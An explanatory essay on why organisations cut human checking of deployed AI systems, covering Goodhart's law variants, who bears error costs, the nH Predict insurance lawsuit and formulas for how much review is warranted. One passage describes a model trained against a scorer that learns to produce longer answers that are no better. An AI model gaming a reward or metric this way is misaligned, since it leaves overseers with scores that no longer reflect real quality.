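# How organisational incentives favour cheap, unsupervised AI deployment, and how to correct them

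## Why removing human checks can look like good performance

Checking an AI system's work takes staff time, so an organisation that checks less of it saves money almost at once. The harm from the errors that then get through is harder to see, because it appears months later, or in another department's budget, or falls on customers, patients and other people outside the organisation. Managers who cut checking can therefore report a success even when the harm outweighs the savings.

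Suppose a company's customer support chatbot answers 10,000 contacts a month, and a member of staff reads each answer before it goes out, at a cost of $1 per answer. This review cuts the share of wrong answers from 5% to 1%. On average, a wrong answer costs the company $10 in repeat calls and refunds, and costs the customer $40 in wasted time and money never claimed back. The company rewards the support team for contacts handled without staff, so the team drops the review.

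This looks successful on the team's own figures, because staff handle none of the 10,000 contacts and the company saves $10,000 a month. But customers now get 400 more wrong answers a month. Those errors cost $20,000, of which customers bear $16,000 and the company $4,000. The company is still $6,000 better off, but the company and its customers together are $10,000 worse off.

The team's score leaves out $4,000 that its own company pays, and the company has no financial reason to count the other $16,000. People often treat these as one problem, but fixing one can leave the other unsolved.

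### What counts as human checking

The company in this example is a deployer, an organisation that puts an AI system to use, whether or not it built the system. Post-deployment oversight is human checking of a system in use, and it takes four forms. Staff can approve each action before it takes effect, as the support team used to do. They can audit a sample of past outputs. They can monitor totals such as complaint rates and step in when these change. They can also handle appeals, which depend on someone affected noticing the error and asking for a person to review it.

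Deployment is unsupervised when the system's outputs take effect without a person checking them first. A deployer can still audit such a system every month, but loses the chance to stop errors before they reach anyone.

The four forms are poor substitutes for one another. Approval costs more with every extra decision, so it is the obvious one to cut. Appeals are cheap for the deployer partly because customers have to find the errors, but a customer who believes a wrong answer never appeals. Monitoring depends on what the records contain. Kaizo's *Why Deflection Rate Hides Your Worst Conversations*, a guide from a software vendor, describes one customer who got the right answer, one who gave up, and one who accepted a confident wrong answer. All three leave the same record, a ticket that no human touched. Kaizo has an interest in selling audits, but any count of untouched tickets will, by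 definition, treat these customers as the same. Somebody has to read a sample of the conversations to tell them apart.

### Goodhart's law and its relatives

A proxy metric is a quantity that an organisation measures and rewards in place of a goal that is harder to measure. The number of contacts handled without staff is a proxy for the number of problems solved. The best-known warning about proxy metrics comes from monetary policy.

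Around 1970 the Bank of England asked Charles Goodhart, one of its advisers, to estimate how much money the British public would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, which suggested that interest rates alone could keep monetary growth in check, and the Bank used this as one argument for ending direct controls on bank lending. New arrangements replaced the controls in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, a total that includes interest-bearing deposits. A Bank study, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, found that total holdings kept growing faster than the equations predicted, and pointed to changes in how banks behaved under the new arrangements. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributed much of the breakdown to competition between banks, which offered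 such good deposit rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it again.

Similar estimates failed in most developed countries in those years, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure was almost always in whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He made this the basis of a joking footnote in his paper for a conference in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, lists his paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law. The law, as worded in Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*, is that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

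Such a regularity may have been real at first. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales may well predict births a year or so later, but if a government restricted them to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings. Similarly, most contacts that ended without staff involvement may have ended with the problem solved before anyone earned a bonus for them.

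The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audit in British universities. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* quotes it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is broader than Goodhart's statement and doesn't mention statistical relationships or government control.

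The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes, arguably before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more a social indicator is used in decisions, the more it is exposed to "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell thus went further than Goodhart or Strathern, since he argued that the work itself gets worse as the indicator becomes less reliable. In one of his examples, an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, and they conducted quick, ineffective interviews as a result.

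### Four ways a proxy metric fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people group under that law. It uses *G* for the goal and *M* for the metric.

In the regressional variant, the metric *M* equals the goal *G* plus random noise, so selecting for a high *M* also selects for lucky noise. A deployer that tries out twenty chatbots and buys the top scorer should expect it to do somewhat worse in live use than in the trial. If true quality and noise both follow normal distributions with equal spread, a chatbot that scored ten points above average can be expected to have a true quality only five points above average. This variant affects every imperfect metric, but it seems the easiest to correct, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) remarks, because a Bayesian estimate can allow for the noise.

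That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analysed the same simple sum and found only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. But when very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), higher scores at the top of the range go with worse results. A quality score that is usually slightly off but occasionally wildly wrong carries this danger, and a few months of ordinary results might not reveal it.

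The extremal variant arises when pressure on the metric pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. For example, a chatbot that handled password resets reliably starts taking billing disputes, where a contact that ends without staff involvement more often means the customer gave up. Gartner (2026), a research firm, advises service managers to begin with issue types with a proven high rate of successful resolution, and to widen a chatbot's scope only once it performs reliably. This is sensible protection against this variant in particular.

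In the causal variant, the deployer's intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. If a company removes the "speak to a person" button, more contacts end without staff, but no more problems get solved. The same thing can happen when a model is trained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so an automatic scorer may learn to favour length, and training a model against that scorer then produces longer answers that are no better.

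The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. For example, a vendor that earns a fee for every contact its chatbot closes might set the chatbot to close conversations after two minutes of silence. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this variant, named after the story that British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The support team in the opening case also fits, although nobody on it needs to be dishonest, because the company changed what the team wanted and the team found the easiest way to get it.

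Fewer checks also increase the incentive to game a proxy metric. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models an author who divides effort between work that would survive a careful check and work that merely looks good. Reviewers check carefully with probability *q*, and polishing appearances yields (1 − *q*)γ per unit of effort, where γ measures how well polish works on reviewers who do not check. Once that yield matches what the first unit of honest effort would bring, honest effort drops to zero. Suppose γ is 2 and the first unit of honest effort yields 1.5. Some honest effort survives when reviewers check half the submissions, because polish then yields 1, but none survives when they check a fifth, because polish then yields 1.6. The model concerns scientific publishing, so applying it to chatbot vendors or support teams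 is an analogy. It does suggest that a deployer should not cut checks because of a good record built up while those checks were in place.

### A measurement fault and a cost-bearing fault

In all four variants, somebody wants *G* but rewards *M* by mistake or for convenience. Some deployers have made no such mistake. A company can measure its own interests perfectly and still leave out the external cost of an error, which is the part that falls on people other than the deployer ($40 out of every $50 in the support case).

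Suppose instead that the company pays $45 of each $50 error and the customer pays $5. Dropping the review now costs the company $18,000 a month to save $10,000, but the team's score improves exactly as before. This is a measurement fault, because the metric omits error costs that the company itself will pay. If the company added repeat calls and refunds to the score, it would bring the review back out of self-interest.

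If the company pays $10, as in the original split, and uses the same improved score, dropping the review saves $10,000 and costs the company $4,000. Dropping it is therefore in the company's interest even if the score captures that interest perfectly. The fault lies in who bears the costs, so the company can't fix it by measuring its own costs better.

Only the measurement fault is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a relationship between a proxy and a goal "which the optimizer intends", and under a pure cost-bearing fault the deployer's proxy still tracks the deployer's goal. A government that treats company profits as a sign of public benefit is also relying on a bad proxy, but that proxy is the government's, and the company cannot fix it by redesigning its own reports.

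Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe both faults within one theory. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Part of the damage they predict is a measurement problem, since agents produce work that satisfies the visible metrics but misses what people wanted. The rest occurs because firms keep the gains from unverified systems and spread the risk, which makes deploying them "privately rational". The model is theoretical, so it explains how such an incentive can arise but not how many deployers face it today.

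The two faults can occur separately or together, and the table gives an example of each combination.

| | The deployer pays most of the cost of errors | Other people pay most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **The metric includes the deployer's own error costs** | Neither fault. A retailer's system approves refunds, the retailer funds the mistaken ones, and the team's score subtracts them. No remedy needed. | Cost-bearing fault. An insurer's system rejects valid claims. The insurer tracks all its own costs accurately, and patients pay for the treatment. Remedy: make the insurer bear the cost, through liability, insurance or regulation. |
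| **The metric leaves those costs out** | Measurement fault. A software firm counts the tasks its coding agent finishes and ignores the hours its engineers later spend on repairs. Remedy: change the metrics, targets or budgets inside the firm. | Both faults. The support team scores points for contacts handled without staff, while customers absorb most of the cost of wrong answers. Remedy: both kinds, since a better metric brings in only the company's $4,000. |

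It is easier to make the case inside an organisation for fixing a measurement fault, because whoever finds it can show managers the money they are losing. That argument fails for a cost-bearing fault, where the losses fall on other people. Fixing it means changing who pays, unless the deployer chooses to count those losses as its own. Catalini and colleagues therefore ask policymakers for liability rules that make firms bear the risks they create.

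The distinction between the faults can change over time, because some external costs later fall on the company. In Gartner's survey, only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Many of the rest will presumably want a person next time, and the company will pay for that call. A company that counts only this month's refunds may underestimate its own share of the damage.

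Reducing checks is justified when it saves more than it costs, counting everyone's costs. A general formula for how much checking is warranted follows from this comparison. If a wrong answer in the support case cost $20 in total instead of $50, the 400 extra errors would cost $8,000 a month, less than the $10,000 saved by dropping the review. Dropping it would also be justified if errors still cost $50 each but the chatbot improved, so that 2% of unreviewed answers were wrong instead of 5%. If review still reduced the error rate to 1%, dropping it would add only 100 errors, costing $5,000. Customers would still be worse off because of those 100 errors, though, unless the company used part of its saving to compensate them.

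## Working out who pays when the system is wrong

The support company in the opening example gained by dropping its review because it paid only $10 of the $50 that an average wrong answer cost. Its borne share, written *s*, was therefore 0.2, where *s* is the fraction of the total cost of errors that the deployer pays. Companies don't publish *s*, so anyone who wants it has to estimate it, and the easiest way to begin is to follow a single error.

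### Following one error to everyone who pays

Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that a working device needs a new part. The customer spends $30 on the part and loses time worth $12, then calls again, which costs the company $8 in staff time. The total cost *L* is $50. If the company later refunds the part, *L* is still $50, because the refund only moves the $30 cost from the customer to the company.

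Costs charged to another department's budget count towards *s*, since the company pays them even if the support team never sees them, but costs to relatives, business partners and taxpayers do not. When an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a nursing-home stay, for example, the patient may pay for the care or go without it, and a daughter may miss several weeks of work. The insurer may also bear some of the cost, because it has to pay the hospital if the patient falls at home and is readmitted.

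### Estimating the share

Most of a customer's loss reaches the company only through a claim. The customer has to notice the error, complain or sue, win, and then get the money back. Multiplying the fractions that get through each step gives the share of customers' losses that the company repays. With made-up figures:

0.5 (notice) × 0.2 (complain or sue) × 0.6 (succeed) × 0.8 (of the loss repaid) = 0.048

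Out of 1,000 customers given wrong answers, 500 notice, 100 of those complain, 60 win, and each winner gets back 80% of the loss. The company therefore repays 4.8% of the $42 the average customer lost, or about $2. Adding the $8 for repeat calls brings the company's cost to $10 of the $50 total, which is the *s* of 0.2 in the opening example.

Each fraction applies only to the customers who passed the previous step. A deployer can measure the fractions by auditing a random sample of outputs for errors, then checking which affected customers complained and what they received. Complaint records alone aren't enough, because they leave out customers who never noticed the error.

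Because the fractions multiply, one low fraction keeps the product low. If the company fully repaid the customers who won, the product would rise only from 0.048 to 0.06. If it told every affected customer about the error, and they complained at the same rate as before, the product would double to 0.096. Errors may also become harder to notice as AI systems take on longer tasks. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely adopted systems produced chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds.

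An estimate of *s* should weight each case by the money at stake, because counting cases equally can mislead when losses differ in size. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 customers lose $20 each and get back 2% on average, while ten lose $2,220 each, hire lawyers and get back 60%. The average loss is still $42, and the average repayment rate is under 3%. But the company repays about a third of all the money lost, because the ten large claims make up more than half of the losses. Weighting can also lower the estimate, since very ill patients may lose the most and be the least able to appeal.

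Lost customers and a damaged reputation further raise the company's share of the loss, *s*. If one wrong answer in 100 drives away a customer who would have brought in $300 of future profit, each wrong answer costs the company another $3 on average, and *s* rises from 0.2 to 0.26. Most of that profit probably goes to a competitor, so it adds little to *L*, but losing it deters the company just as a refund would. The opening example leaves out this lost profit. The deterrent only works when customers notice the error and can leave, and someone claiming a state benefit can't go elsewhere.

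### How the cost moves away from the deployer

A rejected job applicant rarely learns how a screening tool scored them, let alone whether the score was wrong. Other people know about a mistake but give up because an appeal takes time, paperwork and confidence, which they often lack when they need to appeal.

Contract terms reduce what customers can recover through the remaining claims. If a company limits its liability to twelve months' fees, a customer who pays $20 a month can recover at most $240, or a tenth of a $2,400 loss. Such a cap generally doesn't bind bystanders harmed by the system, because they never signed the contract.

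Other terms send disputes to private arbitration and bar customers from joining together in a class action. The US Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The dissenting justices quoted another judge's remark that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". AT&T's clause did promise at least $7,500 to any customer who won more in arbitration than the company's last offer, and the trial court thought the couple who sued would do better that way than in a class action. Generous terms like these help people who file a claim, but they do much less to raise the borne share if hardly anyone files.

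When a deployer buys its system from a vendor, the deployer can argue that the model was faulty, and the vendor can argue that the deployer set it up badly or used it for the wrong task. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act also divides responsibility, with separate obligations for the supplier of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer. A customer in dispute with all of them will probably need records that only they hold. If the vendor ends up paying, the cost at least falls on a company that can improve the system. The incentive to improve it disappears if nobody pays, or if the company at fault is too poor to pay and its insurance excludes AI.

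Harm can also be spread so thinly that no single victim has much reason to make a claim, as when a system overcharges a million people by $3 each and does $3 million of damage in total. Other harm appears only after the legal deadline for a claim has passed or the manager who reduced the checks on the system has taken another job.

Blame can fall on the staff who work closest to the system. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares them with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. These staff instead protect the technology, by taking the blame for a system they had little control over. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. The pilots received much of the blame, although reliance on automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. The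 legal scholar Melanie Fink uses the term "liability sponge" for a related risk under the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The overseer may be held responsible for failures that they had no realistic chance of preventing.

A company that blames an employee usually still has to pay damages, since employers in many countries are liable for their employees' mistakes at work. But blaming the employee protects the company's reputation and lets managers treat the error as one person's lapse and leave the system unchanged. Doctors and other licensed professionals are more exposed, because patients can often sue them personally.

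### The nH Predict lawsuit

Most of these routes can be seen in US health insurance. Medicare is the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member to provide at least the same basic cover. The insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care, at least in the short run, so wrongly refusing to cover treatment can save it money.

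In November 2023, patients and bereaved families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program developed by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 for $2.5 billion. The case concerns post-acute care, such as nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million other patients to predict a length of stay and a discharge date.

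The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to override patients' doctors. They say it set staff a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from the predictions. When patients asked for their nH Predict reports, staff allegedly refused, saying the information was proprietary. The plaintiffs also allege that the company counted on few people appealing, and that it moved some costs to taxpayers by directing patients to traditional Medicare.

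Two of the plaintiffs' best-known figures call for caution. They say the model has a 90% error rate because they believe that more than 90% of refusals are reversed on appeal. Even if they are right about appeals, the reversal rate covers only contested refusals, which were probably less justified than the rest. Their claim that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal comes from a study of a different market, the individual plans sold under the Affordable Care Act.

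UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told the trade publication Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (repeated in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). Medicare told insurers in 2024 guidance that an algorithm may assist with a decision, but that the insurer must still consider the individual patient's circumstances.

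UnitedHealth's account of its use of nH Predict has become more specific. In February 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota recorded in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the company denied any use of the tool. By March 2026, according to the same court's *Order* (2026), the company was arguing that it had not used the tool before July 2019, that naviHealth did not use it for rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals, and that the tool did not make coverage decisions. The judge left the last question for later, and the court has not yet found that nH Predict decided anyone's coverage or that any particular refusal was wrong.

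The 2025 ruling also narrowed what the plaintiffs can win. The judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides many state laws. The two that survived, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, rest on insurance documents in which UnitedHealth promises that clinical staff and physicians will make the decisions. To win, the plaintiffs would therefore have to show that the company broke this promise, rather than that patients needed the care.

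*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) describes one measure of damages as the extra premium that members paid for a review process they allegedly didn't get. This measure could cover members who never noticed or appealed a wrongful refusal, which would raise the borne share considerably. UnitedHealth has answered with the "filed rate" doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) lists the doctrine among 23 defences, along with expired time limits, the fault of third parties, and patients' failure to finish their appeals. Many of these defences are standard in US litigation, but any of them could defeat a claim.

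The defence about unfinished appeals matters most for estimating *s*. Medicare law normally requires patients to complete a four-level appeals process before they go to court, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. The District Court let them proceed anyway because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few patients who got near the end of the process so that no case became ready for a judge. The court had to accept these allegations as true at that stage.

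Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar suit in a different court and argues the opposite. *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) contends that the plaintiffs' own successful appeals prove that appealing is not futile. This argument has some merit, since some patients did get their care paid for. But if an insurer can end a case at any time by paying what it already owed, wrongful refusals never cost it more than the original bill and some administrative expenses.

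The Minnesota case is still a long way from a verdict. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them represent other members, and required the case to be ready for trial by 6 December 2027. Those dates may have slipped, because at a hearing on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose other changes. Even on the timetable set in May, a trial would start more than four years after the suit began. Three of the people named as plaintiffs in 2024 have since died, and their estates have replaced them.

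### What Senate investigators found

Alongside the lawsuits, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, also provides evidence. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They examined prior authorisation, in which the insurer must agree to pay before treatment goes ahead.

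UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was introducing several kinds of automation. The 2020 figure may have been unusually low if UnitedHealthcare relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic, as Humana did. But the pandemic can't easily explain why the refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

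A rising refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong. When UnitedHealthcare tested one automated model in early 2021, the minutes of an internal committee recorded faster reviews and more refusals. They attributed the extra refusals to evidence against approval that the first review had missed. That may be correct, and if so, an independent review of a sample of those refusals should have confirmed it. Shorter reviews and lower spending can't confirm it, because they would look the same whether the refusals were right or wrong.

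The insurers did know how much refusals saved. CVS calculated that denying prior authorisation requests for inpatient facilities had saved it more than $660 million in 2018. It later shelved a plan to reduce the number of requests it reviewed, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". At UnitedHealthcare, a working group met in December 2022 to explore using machine learning to predict which refusals of post-acute care would be appealed, and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad refusals early, or to refuse care where an appeal is unlikely. It is unclear from the investigators' summary which purpose the group had in mind.

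The staff wrote that the figures were troubling whether software or people had made the decisions. The insurers, for their part, told the investigators that human reviewers made all final refusals. If staff feel pressure to follow a prediction, though, they may carry the formal responsibility without much freedom to decide, which is the position Elish describes. The District Court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over performance and pay records for staff who make post-acute care recommendations, and these may show how much freedom they had. (Cigna, another insurer, has faced criticism over how quickly its doctors signed off refusals.)

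### Few appeals, many reversals

In 2023, patients and providers appealed 11.7% of the prior authorisation requests that Medicare Advantage insurers refused, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*, 2025). Insurers partly or fully reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered. Multiplying the two rates shows that insurers reversed about 9.6% of all refusals, so roughly nine in ten stood.

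The 82% reversal rate may overstate how many uncontested refusals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some appeals succeed only because a doctor sends in records that were missing the first time. But there are so many uncontested refusals that even a modest error rate would matter. If 20% of them were wrong, insurers would reverse about 96 of every 1,000 refusals on appeal, while about 177 wrong ones would stand.

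The financial incentive is stronger here than in the chatbot example, because the deployer gains money from this kind of error. If an insurer wrongly refuses a $10,000 stay and nobody appeals, it keeps the $10,000. If the patient appeals and wins, the insurer pays the $10,000 it owed anyway, plus the cost of handling the appeal. Hospital readmissions and departing members offset some of the gain. Since *s* measures only the share of costs, anyone estimating *s* for an insurer should also record what the insurer saves from each error.

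Appeals may be much more common for some services than for others. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, published by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, includes a 2026 letter to Humana that summarises two reports by the health department's inspector general. According to the letter, Humana refused 13.5% of requests for skilled nursing facilities, and almost all of those refusals were later overturned. If so, patients or providers must have contested nearly all of them, possibly because hospitals have staff who know the process and want to free the bed. When refusals are overturned this often, the insurer loses most of its saving, but patients still wait and someone else still does the paperwork.

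According to the letter, Humana refused 72% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, while 16 smaller insurers refused an average of 41%. The inspector general said it was unclear why some insurers refused so much more than others. Humana and other large insurers have said since 2024 that they are reducing the burden of prior authorisation.

### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, which pays doctors and hospitals directly, has required prior authorisation for few services. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year trial in six states. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. CMS pays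 each company a share of the spending its reviews prevent.

CMS argues that unnecessary procedures harm patients as well as taxpayers, and it has added safeguards against wrongful refusals. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, patients keep their usual appeal rights, and CMS adjusts the companies' pay according to the quality of their work. The trial excludes emergency care and services where a delay could put patients at substantial risk.

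These safeguards go further than a promise of human review alone. But resubmissions and appeals still depend on a doctor or patient who is willing to pursue the case, and a wrong refusal that nobody contests could look like averted waste in the spending figures. The first year ends on 31 December 2026, so there are no full-year results yet. The most useful figure would be the error rate in a random sample of uncontested refusals, because savings and reversal rates don't reveal those errors.

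### Signs an outsider can check

An outsider usually can't calculate *s*, but can often tell whether it is likely to be low. They can check the terms of service, which are normally public, for a cap on liability, an arbitration clause or a ban on class actions. They can also read the letter or message that delivers a decision. If it doesn't give a specific reason, mention that software was involved or explain how to reach a person, few people will notice an error and fewer will contest it.

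Outsiders have more reason to check a system when its errors save the deployer money, or when the vendor's fee rises with each refusal. If the deployer is a public body, the contract that sets the fee may be open to inspection. Another warning sign is that the organisation disciplines staff after repeated failures but leaves the system unchanged.

Where the figures exist, high reversal rates combined with few appeals are a strong sign that wrong refusals are going uncorrected. Regulators and legislators can demand more detail, and the senators' letter to Humana is a useful model. The senators asked for the number of refusals, appeals and reversals for each type of facility. They also asked how many patients won an appeal against the ending of their cover and then received another notice ending it, and how long the insurer waited before sending that notice. The answers would help to test the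 allegation that patients who win their appeals are then refused again.

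## Calculating how much human checking is warranted

Human review is worth paying for when it prevents more loss than it costs. For society as a whole, this depends on four numbers: the share of decisions that are wrong without review (*p*), the share still wrong after review (*r*), the total cost of one error (*L*) and the cost of reviewing one decision (*c*). A deployer that counts only its own costs may reach a different answer, depending on the share of *L* it bears (the borne share, *s*).

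### The review rule

Suppose a payments company uses an AI system to read invoices and pay them for its business customers. The system gets 3% of payments wrong, for example by paying the wrong supplier or reading $1,250 as $12,500. If an employee checks each payment first, 1% still go wrong. A wrong payment costs everyone involved a combined $400 on average, and each review costs $3.

Without review, the expected loss per payment is *pL*, which is 3% of $400, or $12. With review, the expected cost is *c* + *rL*, which is $3 plus 1% of $400, or $7. Review pays for everyone when the second figure is lower than the first:

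*c* + *rL* < *pL*, or *c* < (*p* − *r*)*L*

Here (*p* − *r*)*L* is $8, so each $3 review prevents $8 of loss.

The company pays the whole cost of the review but only a share *s* of each error. Its own expected cost is *spL* without review and *c* + *srL* with it, so review pays for the company only when:

*c* < *s*(*p* − *r*)*L*

If *s* is 0.25, the company bears $100 of each $400 error. A review that costs $3 then saves it only $2, so it drops the review. It would keep the review only if *s* were above 0.375. The table shows the result of dropping review for a million payments.

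| | The company | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review costs saved | +$3m | $0 | +$3m |
| Cost of 20,000 extra errors | −$2m | −$6m | −$8m |
| Net effect | +$1m | −$6m | −$5m |

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives an equivalent rule and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every decision, because the cost of an error and the skill of the reviewer both vary.

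The rule can also give a break-even error rate. Reviewers in the example catch two thirds of errors, cutting the error rate from 3% to 1%. If they keep catching that share as the system improves, review is worth its cost to everyone combined as long as the system gets more than 1.125% of payments wrong. It is worth its cost to the company only above 4.5%. Between those two rates, the company gains by dropping review, even though review is still worth its cost overall.

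Better reviewers would not change the company's decision. Without review, errors cost it $3 per payment, a quarter of the $12 they cost everyone combined. Reviewers also cost $3 per payment, so even if they caught every error, the company would only break even. Counting everyone's losses, review would be worth paying for if it caught just over a quarter of the errors.

The company has even less incentive to review if it profits from errors, as an insurer can from wrongly refusing claims. If it gains *g* from each error, review saves it money only when *c* < (*p* − *r*)(*sL* − *g*). A gain of $60 per error shrinks the $2 saving to 80 cents. If the gain is above $100, catching errors loses the company money, so it would have a financial reason to refuse even free review.

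The previous section's method of tracing errors to everyone who pays for them gives *s* and *L*, but *r* has to come from a test of the reviewers. That test should count any mistakes the reviewers introduce, and Lonkar recommends recording how often they change a correct output. The rule works best when applied to each type of error separately, because an average *L* can hide large differences between errors. A misspelt description on an invoice might cost nothing, while a wrong bank account might cost thousands of dollars.

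### Reviewing only the riskier cases

A deployer can usually review some payments and not others. If it can tell which payments are more likely to be wrong, it can group them by risk and apply the rule to each group. In the table, the riskiest fifth of the million payments contains two thirds of the errors, and reviewers again catch two thirds of those they see.

| | Payments | Error rate | Loss prevented per $3 review, for everyone | Loss prevented per $3 review, for the company |
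|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 200,000 | 10% | $26.67 | $6.67 |
| The rest | 800,000 | 1.25% | $3.33 | $0.83 |

Reviewing only the riskiest fifth of cases costs $0.6 million instead of $3 million and secures about $4.7 million of the $5 million that full review is worth. The company would also choose this, because each of those reviews saves it $6.67. Ranking cases well by risk can therefore remove most of the conflict between the company's interest and everyone else's without changing who pays.

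How much human checking an AI system needs depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which accuracy alone doesn't show. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One task was to decide whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability requirement, the first needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%. A buyer comparing the two on accuracy would have missed that the first needed nearly a third more review.

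A simple rule based on the model's own confidence may be good enough for choosing which predictions to review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied a model that predicts when a stretch of the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. In its illustrative costs, missing a warm day cost as much as 100 reviews, and a false alarm as much as three. If reviewers are perfect, review is then worthwhile at a 1% risk of error when the model predicts a safe day, but only at a 33% risk when it predicts a warm one. A rule based on the model's confidence sent 31% of days to review, and the total cost, including errors, equalled that of 0.416 reviews per day. A more elaborate risk estimator ranked errors slightly better, but it sent 44% of days to review and raised the total cost to 0.567. Reviewing every day would have cost at least 1.

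The same study found that a risk estimator trained on one river can wrongly rate cases on another as safe, so it used a separate test to send unfamiliar cases to a person. That test flagged every case at ten other monitoring stations. A deployer that extends a system to a new type of customer or document should probably expect to start with full review again. People also need to check a random sample of familiar cases rated low-risk, because otherwise nobody will notice when the ranking goes wrong.

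### Errors that spread

The review rule treats each error as separate, but an AI agent can repeat one mistake many times before anybody notices. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a purchasing agent that relies on a bad vendor page and places forty orders before anyone looks. A clerk who misread the same page would have placed one. Their model gives the expected cost of each action as:

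*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *ba*)

In this formula, *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* is the harm expected from one unreviewed action, and *b* is the rate at which harm grows as more actions go unreviewed. The first term is the cost of review and the second is the cost of harm. If *b* is 1.5 and nobody reviews anything, each action does 2.5 times the harm it would do alone. The model assumes that review stops all harm, so *h* corresponds to (*p* − *r*)*L* in the review rule.

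The cost is lowest where a small change in *a* makes no difference to it. Setting the slope to zero gives −*c* + *h* + 2*bha* = 0, and therefore:

*a* = (*c* − *h*) / 2*bh*

This holds when the answer lies between 0 and 1. If *h* is greater than *c*, the best choice is to review everything.

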